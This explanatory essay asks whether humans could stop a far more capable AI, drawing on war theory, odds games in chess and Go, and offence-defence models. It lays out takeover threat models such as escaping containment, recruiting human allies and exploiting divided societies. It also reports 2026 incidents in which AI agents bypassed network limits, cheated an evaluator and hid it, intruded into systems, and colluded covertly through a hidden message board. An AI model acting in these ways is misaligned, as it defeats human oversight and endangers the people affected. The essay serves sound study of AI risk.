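# Could humans stop a vastly more capable AI? Attack, defence and unequal power in conflict

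## What would it mean to stop a more capable AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some kinds of intellectual work better than people, and several companies aim to build systems that would do nearly all of it better. That prospect has led to a literature on conflict between humans and machines, which draws on military history, computer security, game theory and physics. Its central question is whether people could stop an AI far more capable than any of them if they noticed it acting against human interests. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of how the law might treat such systems, defines the control problem as whether humans could contain or deactivate a system whose capacities exceed their own. It distinguishes this from the alignment problem, which is whether the system's goals would stay consistent with human values. Control matters most when alignment has failed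 or when nobody can tell whether it has.

People disagree widely about whether humans could stop a vastly more capable AI, partly because they interpret the question differently. "More capable" can mean being more skilled or having more resources, "stop" can mean anything from never building the AI to outliving it, and "humans" may or may not include the other AI systems that humans run.

### Capability and resources

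The capability gap between two sides is how much better one is at reaching its goals by planning, inventing, persuading and acting. Resources are what a side holds, such as money, computers, factories, weapons, legal authority and the cooperation of other people. An AI could be far ahead in one and far behind in the other. A newly trained system might out-think every engineer in the company that built it and still own nothing, run on machines that other people can unplug, and affect the world only through text that someone chooses to read. A fairly simple program that manages a power grid has little capability but controls a major resource.

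Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a model can become more or less consequential without itself changing. A database gives it information that its training lacked, and a connection to an outside service lets it carry out an operation that it could previously only describe. They treat authority as distinct from these capabilities. A system may have technical access beyond its formal permissions, or it may have no permissions but influence someone who has them.

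The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, goes further in separating the two. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract concepts, then the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent. He argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built a global empire. A reader replied that humans have to pool different talents through slow social processes, whereas thousands of near-identical copies of one AI could share their goals from the start. Patel's example gives this reply some support, since whatever made Britain powerful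 but not Trevithick might also make a large population of copies powerful.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a similar dispute with their critics. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the pair as splitting "intelligence" into capability and power, and as expecting control to remain mainly with people and organisations. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues instead that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination could take over crucial resources and institutions. Both views could be right at different times, because a side starts with the resources it has, and its capability affects how quickly it can use them to gain more. If so, much depends on how much time the AI gets and what people leave within its reach.

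### The supposed opponent

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but published definitions differ. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines it as AI vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". An argument that starts from MIRI's definition therefore assumes that the AI has greater economic and military capacity than humans, which is a good part of what a war would test.

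MIRI argues that such a system is possible because nothing caps ability at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest, and one program, AlphaGo Zero, passed all human players after three days of learning from scratch. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and it is easier to add computing power to a machine than to enlarge a human brain. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point, but weaker evidence that one system would pass it in every field at about the same time. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and much of what matters in a conflict has neither. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the frontier of AI ability "jagged". Models in 2024, for example, could solve complex physics problems but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

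A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. This definition follows Vermeer (2025), *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND. It covers minor incidents as well as disasters, so Vermeer adds conditions for the extreme case, in which the AI has deep connections to key systems, can survive and function without human maintainers, and has goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. The term has entered official use. In September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave the evidence published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that the word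 makes software sound human and obscures the real issues. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but an AI can meet the definition above without rebelling or bearing ill will.

The AI systems of late 2026 are strong, uneven and sometimes hard to keep within bounds, but they are not the vastly more capable AI that the question supposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the writer Ethan Mollick calls it "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI with the breadth of a human mind). In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch sets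 for employees. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), reports that between May and July, during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, but people could still halt the activity. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel warns that halting this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

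### Advantage, attack and defence

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that how large a lead is needed depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may need to be safe from every existing and future attack. An AI well short of a decisive advantage could therefore still cause a catastrophe, for instance by wrecking the civilisation that supplies its electricity.

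The usual historical comparison is with the United States just after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes how an American plan from that period collapsed once Stalin saw that the Western states could outvote him on the United Nations Security Council. America did not use its lead to rule the world, and four decades of Cold War followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI in such a position would not be held back by many of the things that restrain humans, such as reluctance to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

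The offence-defence balance is the amount of resources an attacker needs to succeed for each unit the defender uses. If an attacker who uses 10 units can beat a defender who uses 100, the balance favours attack by ten to one; if the attacker needs 1,000, it favours defence by the same factor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that considers present technology broadly "offense-dominant" and sees this as a critical factor in the risk of extinction. The balance differs from the capability gap. Even a mediocre attacker does well where attack takes few resources, and some defences may take many resources to break however clever the attacker is.

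In a pre-emptive strike, one side attacks because it believes the other is about to attack. The standard example is the Israeli air attack that opened the Six-Day War in 1967, as Arab armies deployed on Israel's frontiers. In a preventive strike, one side attacks now because it expects the other to be stronger later, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy the other side's power to fight back, as Japan attempted against the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941.

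The names describe different things, so more than one can apply to the same attack, and historians do not use them uniformly. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls Pearl Harbor pre-emptive and treats the 1967 air attack as the pre-emptive opening of a preventive war. *The Notion of a “Pre-emptive War”*, an article in *The Middle East Journal*, counts both pre-emptive and preventive attacks as first strikes and discusses what criteria separate them. Bombing a data centre to keep an AI project from maturing would be preventive in the sense used here, because nobody would claim that the AI was about to attack.

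### Three periods in which humans might act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, says humans could lose control of an AI if three conditions hold together: its goal differs from what people intended, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. The conditions that people can still remove depend on when they act.

Before the AI exists, stopping it means not building it. There is no machine opponent yet, so there is no capability gap to overcome. The difficulty is getting companies and governments to agree, and holding them to the agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, believe that humanity is on course to build systems that substantially outperform human experts in all cognitive domains, and that catastrophe is the likely result by default. Their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*,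 therefore concerns what governments could do before such systems are built. MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the disaster, and places its hopes in this period.

While the AI runs only on known machines, stopping it means switching it off or containing it (letting it run but limiting what it can reach). People have most of the physical advantages at this stage. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that disconnecting a model, revoking its permissions or shutting down its hardware is often a practical and effective safeguard. It works only if people identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can get at, and interrupt those components without creating a worse hazard.

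Each condition can fail. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. If a hospital network or payments system depends on the AI, its operators have a strong reason to leave the AI running. *From Slaves to Synths?* suggests that a superintelligence might also predict and neutralise attempts to limit it, or manipulate people into compliance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

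Once copies of the AI are running on many machines in many countries, humans can no longer shut it down at a single point. The remaining options are to destroy it, deter it or survive it. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and looks only at measures with worldwide reach, such as a global shutdown of the Internet. Deterrence would mean ensuring that the AI would lose more than it gained by attacking humans. Vermeer does not analyse deterrence, but thinks it would probably be a critical part of any overall strategy.

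Survival is the most modest aim. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. People who escaped all three would have survived in the full sense, even if the AI were still running. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports some writers' view that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, and that nobody could then regain control of it or change its goals.

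The boundaries between the periods are less clear in practice, because a program can run on known machines and act on others. According to Moody, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and the company seems to have known for months before disclosing it. For most of that time, nobody outside the company could have said how far the agents' activity extended. Governments could face the same uncertainty on a larger scale. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need that emerged was identifying who or what was behind the attack.

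### Humans alone and humans with AI allies

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers reason about AI risk, sets out a common argument that AI will reach human-level intelligence and quickly surpass it. On this argument, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest it, and the imbalance exposes them to catastrophe. Every step compares the AI with unaided people. If people have AI systems of their own, it no longer follows directly that they cannot contest a rogue AI. The relevant gap is then between the rogue AI and the best AI that reliably works for humans. That gap might be close to nothing if the rogue AI is one copy of a widely used model, and enormous if it is the only system of its kind.

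Vermeer considers AI tools built to hunt down a rogue AI, but regards them as speculative and notes that people might lose control of the hunters too. Other AIs do not automatically side with humans, and the evidence from 2026 is not reassuring. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, describe agents that communicated and collaborated with one another before the attack on Hugging Face, and the UN panel adds that they did so across runs that were supposed to stay separate. Systems with similar training may share the same faults, in which case adding more of them would not give humans more allies. The rogue AI could also have many copies of itself, and could persuade or pay people to help it.

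Patel expects automated firms to beat everyone else in ordinary commercial competition, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. In that future, humanity might never fight a war against "the AI", but people could still lose most of their influence. The claim that unaided humans would lose to a superintelligence is compatible with the claim that humans with strong and trustworthy AIs could hold out against one. If people who make these claims disagree, it is about how far the leading system will be ahead of the next best, and whether anyone will be able to tell which side the next best is on.

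## How often does the weaker side win?

Whether humans could hold out against a far more capable opponent depends partly on how large an advantage it takes to win, and past conflicts give some evidence about this. Wars are mostly evidence about unequal resources, because the people on the two sides were about equally clever, while games between people and computers are mostly evidence about unequal skill. The closest thing to an experiment that tests skill against resources is a chess match in which the computer starts without some of its pieces.

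### Skill against numbers

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently worked out equations for two forces that wear each other down. The equations give two answers for how much better a small force must be to make up for its size, depending on how many of its enemies can attack at once.

The linear law describes combat with hand weapons. Only the people at the front can fight, so a battle is like a long series of duels. If each fighter on side A beats k opponents on average before falling, side B loses k fighters for every one that A loses. With A₀ and B₀ for the starting numbers, and A and B for those still fighting:

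k(A₀ − A) = B₀ − B

Side A wins a fight to the finish if kA₀ is greater than B₀. The same law holds for artillery that fires into an area without aiming at individual targets. A larger force has more guns but also presents more targets, so each side's losses are proportional to the two sides' numbers multiplied together (dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB). Dividing the second equation by the first cancels AB, so the ratio of B's losses to A's is fixed at a/b, which serves as k.

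The square law describes aimed fire. Everyone can shoot at once, and several people can shoot at the same target, so each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing these gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating from the start of the battle gives:

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

Side A now wins if aA₀² is greater than bB₀². The size of each force is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the incoming shots over more people.

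Suppose 100 fighters face 1,000. To be evenly matched, each of the 100 must be 10 times as effective as an opponent under the linear law and 100 times as effective under the square law. If each is 25 times as effective, the smaller side wins under the linear law with 60 survivors. Under the square law, all 100 die and about 866 of their opponents survive.

A small force can do much better by splitting up its enemy. If the same 1,000 opponents arrive in ten separate groups of 100, the small force needs to be only 10 times as effective, even under the square law. A side with better plans but ordinary fighters could gain a great deal by keeping its opponents apart. If that side is an AI that can run many copies of itself, it might also not stay outnumbered.

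*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. Real battles fit this scheme poorly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reviews the two usual test cases, the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945 and the tank battle at Kursk in 1943. At Iwo Jima, the square law accounts for 99% of the variation in the data, but the linear law accounts for 90% and a logarithmic version 94%, so the battle does little to show which is right. At Kursk, the basic laws failed to match the daily casualties, even when analysts divided the battle into phases.

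Another problem is that analysts estimate each side's effectiveness after the battle, from the losses they are trying to explain. Under the laws, the outcome is also certain, whereas contest success functions give each side a chance of winning. The laws are more useful for seeing why numbers might matter a lot than for predicting who wins. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz reached a similar view from history alone, concluding that in the Europe of his day even the most talented general would find it very hard to beat an enemy twice as strong.

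### Wars between unequal states

Weaker sides have nonetheless won many wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001) identified the asymmetric wars fought since 1800. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

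In a later book with the same title, Arreguin-Toft found that the strong side won 71.5% of 200 such wars up to 2003. That share fell from 88.2% in 1800–1849 to 79.5%, 65.1% and 48.8% in the next three half-centuries. According to an essay from the Swedish war-sciences academy KKrVA, the trend has continued since.

The weak sides in this count were often not very weak. The measure multiplies population by army size, so a state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its army counts as the strong side. The 2001 study also treats stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, and it leaves out every case in which the weak side saw it had no chance and gave in without a war. A much stronger side therefore probably gets its way well over 71.5% of the time.

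Arreguín-Toft attributes the upsets to strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, as when armies meet in battle. An indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. For the weak this means guerrilla war, and for the strong it means what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly through attacks on civilians. When both sides chose the same approach, the strong side won 76% of the wars. When one chose a direct approach and the other an indirect one, the weak side won 63%. These mismatched wars lasted 4.9 years on average, against 2.7 for the others. He thinks the delay defeats the strong because their leaders have promised a quick victory and must either escalate or look incompetent.

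His figures suggest that strategy explains only part of the weak side's success. They imply about 22 mismatched wars out of some 170. The weak side won about 14 of these, but it also won about 35 of the rest, where on his theory nothing should have shielded it from the other side's power. Mismatched wars rose from 6% of the total in the first half-century to 22% in the last. At the win rates he reports, that increase should have raised the weak side's share of victories by about six percentage points, but the share rose by nearly 40. The link between mismatched strategies and weak-side victories is stronger if phases of a war are counted separately, with the weak side winning 78% of mismatched phases and 23% of matched ones. Even so, something else must have changed over the two centuries, and the spread of nationalism and of modern small arms are obvious candidates.

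An older theory attributes such wins to unequal resolve. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, noted that the insurgents who drove out France and the United States could never have invaded either country. The insurgents were fighting an occupier, so the war was total for them, while the outside power fought a limited war that had to compete with everything else its voters and politicians wanted. Even at the height of the ground war in Vietnam, the United States had less than a quarter of one per cent of its population there. French troops destroyed the rebels' organisation in Algiers, but their brutality helped turn opinion in France against the war, and the French gave up within four years. According to Mack, the insurgents won by wearing down their opponent's political ability to continue, which they could do even from a military stalemate or defeat.

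Arreguín-Toft objects to Mack's theory on the grounds that strong states often persuade themselves that a small war is vital. Britain fought the Boers because it believed its hold on India depended on the sea route past the Cape. He adds that the theory does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why the weak have won more often over time.

### Would these advantages help humans against an AI?

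Either side could be the weaker one. An AI that had just escaped control, with great skill but few resources, would be the weaker side at first. Like a guerrilla force, it would benefit from avoiding open confrontation, hiding where people were reluctant to strike, and waiting while they argued over whether removing it was worth the disruption. Humans would become the weaker side only if the AI had gained control of extensive resources.

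In that case, unequal resolve would probably help humans less than it helped the Vietnamese or the Algerians. People fighting for survival would have every reason to persist, but Mack's argument also depends on the opponent losing the will to fight. An AI has no voters, bereaved families or rival politicians pressing it to stop. It might still stop if the fighting used up computers and electricity that it had a better use for, so resistance could work if humans caused losses that mattered to its goals. But they could not count on anyone on its side objecting to the harm done to humans.

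Guerrillas also need a sanctuary, such as difficult terrain or a border the enemy will not cross, and people who will give them food and information. These protections can fail even against human opponents. The Murids of the Caucasus held off the Russian army for decades from forests and mountain forts, until the Russians felled the forests and destroyed the forts with heavy artillery. An AI with good sensors and many machines might find people more easily than the Russians found the Murids, if it considered the search worth the effort.

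The most worrying condition for a weaker side's victory is restraint by the stronger side. Arreguín-Toft points out that guerrillas leave their farms and families under enemy control, so they face extreme losses if the enemy is willing to destroy the population. In 1900 the Boer commanders chose to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted British civility. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. An AI indifferent to human life would have less reason to hold back than the British did.

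Occupation is hard because the conqueror usually wants something from the conquered, such as labour, taxes or obedience. If an AI relied on people to run power stations and repair its machines, it would face a similar problem, and a general refusal to work could hurt it badly. If it did not need people, it would have no reason to govern them and might avoid these difficulties entirely. Guerrilla successes are therefore reassuring mainly while the AI depends on human society.

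### Small forces that took over large societies

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best-known cases of a small group overcoming a far larger society. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses them to argue that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire in 1521, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and conquered it. Around the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports of the Indian Ocean trade for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks these men succeeded mainly through better technology and strategy. He says he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that reading more history did not change his overall opinion.

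Local allies seem to have been essential to Cortés's victory over the Aztecs. According to Kokotajlo, he made the final assault on their capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Alone, the Spaniards would have needed to be at least 80 times as effective as their opponents under the linear law, and 6,400 times under the square law. With their allies, they had roughly equal numbers. The conquest was arguably mostly a war between native states, which a small group of foreigners started and then exploited. This may make it a better precedent for AI, because an AI with few resources could also win by recruiting one group of people against another. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them too.

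Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and when Cortés returned to the capital he found that the Aztec chain of command had collapsed. One reply is that disease did not help Europeans in the same way in Asia, where Afonso still won. But Afonso also conquered the least, taking trading ports rather than whole civilisations.

The role of luck is harder to judge. Cortés nearly lost everything when his men had to fight their way out of the capital overnight, with heavy casualties. Kokotajlo also chose commanders who succeeded, and a proper test would count the expeditions that failed. Two conquests within about a dozen years are hard to attribute to chance, but both involved an epidemic and an enemy that had never met Europeans before. The cases show that a small force can take over a large society that is divided and in crisis, but they are much weaker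 evidence that superior skill would have been enough without those conditions.

### Chess with missing pieces

In an odds game, the stronger player gives up some material before the first move. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned largely by playing against itself, and volunteers have tuned versions of it to play well from losing positions. Reports from the project describe a match Leela played without a knight (*Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, 2024), games it played without a rook (*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025) and a challenge in which it gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

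| Leela's handicap | Human opponents | Time for the human | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, from club level to international master | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
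| Queen for knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Masters used to regard an extra rook as an easy win, but in Jerusalem the human winners had to play almost perfectly. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97% on a standard measure of accuracy, and some people lost with scores above 90%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something, while the people who won found ways to simplify. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2400 would now break even against it with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight.

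Thinking time made a large difference. In games at rook odds, people played about 600 rating points better at the slow speed than in blitz, roughly the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster. Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the organisers added one second a move after strong players kept losing. Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, was the only entrant to finish ahead at that speed, and he had a losing score on his first day.

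In July 2026 a Go match produced a similar result. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The match report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) values this at about 17 points. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. He lost the first game badly. In the second he chose an opening that quickly filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by 4.5 points. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that he won the deciding game by 11.5 points.

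These games are good evidence that a big enough lead in resources can make up for a large gap in skill, and that the lead needs to be bigger when people have less time. A side that is ahead does best to keep things simple and avoid unnecessary fights. The organisers set the time limits in these games, but in a real conflict the faster side would often set the pace, and an AI would have good reason to give people less time to think.

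### Weak players who beat superhuman programs

People have also beaten Go programs without any head start, by exploiting a flaw. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained only to beat KataGo. It does not play Go well in general. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports a 97.3% win rate for the attacker against KataGo at a superhuman setting. One of the researchers learned the trick and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

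KataGo remained vulnerable after its developer tried to fix the weakness, even though amateurs can easily see the danger and defend against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One was the developer's own, which added examples of the ring to the program's training. It worked well against the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker won 56% of its games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even when the program examined 65,536 positions before each move. Another new attacker exploited an unrelated blunder, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing. This attacker beat the network of December 2023 in 91% of games at a lower but still superhuman setting, after using 6% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

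In further tests by Tseng and colleagues, more training and more search made the attacks harder but did not stop them. An attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds, and the final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, still won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions a move. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% when the defender examined 65,536 positions a move.

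The third repair changed the type of neural network. KataGo and other Go programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and this might have explained why they misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a transformer, the design behind most language models, but the same trick beat it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer attributes the weakness to a lack of practice. Rings rarely form when the program plays itself, and they vary so much that examples of some do not teach it to handle the rest.

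KataGo itself moved to transformer networks in August 2026 and has become stronger. Its public list of updates through September includes no fix for the ring. Given what happened to the earlier transformer, the new design alone probably did not remove the problem. Shin does not seem to have used the flaw in his match, so his victory is separate evidence.

The Go attacks are evidence that a system can be superhuman on average without being superhuman everywhere. They are weaker evidence that people would find a usable flaw in time, because the attackers could lose games without consequence while training against a frozen copy of KataGo. That copy could not learn from its defeats, and the attackers could look up what its network would do in any position.

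Unlimited retries also make the humans' results in the odds games look better. Xiong could recover from a bad first day, and Shin found a plan that worked only after losing a game. If the first defeat in a conflict with an AI were final, Shin's first game would be a better guide than his match result.

The fixed rules of chess and Go exclude advantages that both sides could have in a real conflict. Everyone can see the whole board, the sides take turns, and nobody can invent a new piece or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides. A much more capable AI might gain most from doing what these rules prevent, as Cortés gained most from allies he won over after landing. But the rules also restricted Leela's opponents, whereas people facing a real AI could try to cut off its electricity or refuse to deal with it.

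People might also get some retries, because while they still have a copy of an AI under control, they can attack it as often as they like and record what works. Different AIs can also share the same flaw. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring trick worked on at least five superhuman programs besides KataGo. It is unknown whether a weakness found in one AI would survive in a vastly more capable successor, but KataGo still had this one after growing considerably stronger between 2022 and 2024.

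## Does greater capability favour attack or defence?

The programs that beat KataGo took a small fraction of the computing that went into KataGo, and its developer still could not stop them. If attack always took that much less effort than defence, humans would have little hope of protecting a whole civilisation from a more capable AI. Theorists of war have argued for decades about when attack is easier than defence, and some now ask what happens when technology improves both at once. Computer security offers the most direct evidence, because attackers and defenders already use AI to search software for flaws.

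### The theory and its critics

The modern theory goes back to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. The dilemma is that when a state arms only to protect itself, it makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that this is worse when attack is easier than defence, because each state then has more to fear from the others and more reason to strike first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that Jervis described the ease of attack in two ways. An attacker might get more for its money than a defender, or it might gain by moving first.

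In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance between attack and defence as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's, as above, but only for taking territory. They treated the advantage of moving first separately.

Jack Levy objected in 1984 that the notion of an offence-defence balance was too vague to be useful. Some writers meant the ease of conquest, others the properties of particular weapons, and others the incentive to strike first, so a conclusion that held in one sense could fail in another. A cost ratio answers part of this objection by fixing what to measure, but it leaves open which causes to include. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, counts everything that affects an attacker's chances, from technology and geography to nationalism and psychology, except the quantity of arms.

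This number depends on so many factors that it is hard to know before a war, and leaders have often misjudged it. Bressler and colleagues list invasions that were expected to be quick but turned into years of attrition, including Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia in 1914, Germany's on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's on Iran in 1980.

Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that there may be no single balance between attack and defence, and speak instead of a balance for a particular goal, form of conflict and set of opponents. On this view, it might be easy for an AI to disrupt a country's hospitals but very hard for it to occupy the country, so nobody could say whether humans can defend themselves without specifying the kind of attack.

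### From effort to the chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns the efforts of two opponents into each one's chance of winning. One common form, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, gives the attacker's chance as:

P = αAʳ / (αAʳ + Dʳ)

A and D are the attacker's and defender's resources. α is how effective the attacker's resources are compared with the defender's, and r is how strongly the quantity of resources counts. A capability gap therefore changes α, while a resource gap changes A or D.

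Under Lanchester's laws, 100 fighters who are each 25 times as effective as their 1,000 opponents are certain to win or certain to lose, depending on which law applies. Under the formula above, they have a 71% chance of winning if r is 1 and a 20% chance if r is 2.

Doubling both A and D makes no difference in this formula. A definition by another theorist, Sean Lynn-Jones, contains the same assumption. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defender who spends $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to overcome one who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is often wrong. They use a more general function, whose result can be a probability or a degree of success, and ask how the balance shifts as both sides invest more.

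### When both sides grow

Their first model is a ground invasion. The defender must guard several points along a front without knowing where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker masses its own at a few points. To break through at a point, the attacker needs some multiple of the defender's strength there. Only a limited number of troops can fight effectively in one place.

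Suppose a defender must spread its troops evenly across ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops per side, and the attacker needs a local advantage of 2 to 1. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 units defeating the defenders and gets 0.8 through. With two units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do. Growth in both forces helps the attacker at first, because it can mass more troops against thinly defended points, but eventually helps the defender, because every point becomes well defended.

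Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. One of their examples is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries' resources had been doubled.

Their second model concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has N flaws. The two sides search independently, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to be left with this many zero days:

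A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used similar tools and tended to find the same flaws, the defender would do better.

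The same pattern appears wherever a fully covered point is safe, the defender can cover every point, and thinner coverage leaves gaps for the attacker. In missile defence, the defender probably cannot cover every point. In a standard model, a ship's defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. If each missile faces two interceptors, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get past, which is one out of four or 100 out of 400. The defender cannot close the gaps by adding interceptors, because they would get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and coordinate.

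In the invasion and software models, a complete defence holds against an attacker of any size. Once the defender in the example above has five units, an attacker with 500 gets nothing through. But a more capable attacker might also have better tactics, not just more units. If those tactics let it win at a point with half the defender's strength, where it used to need twice as much, troops would get through even if the defender filled every point.

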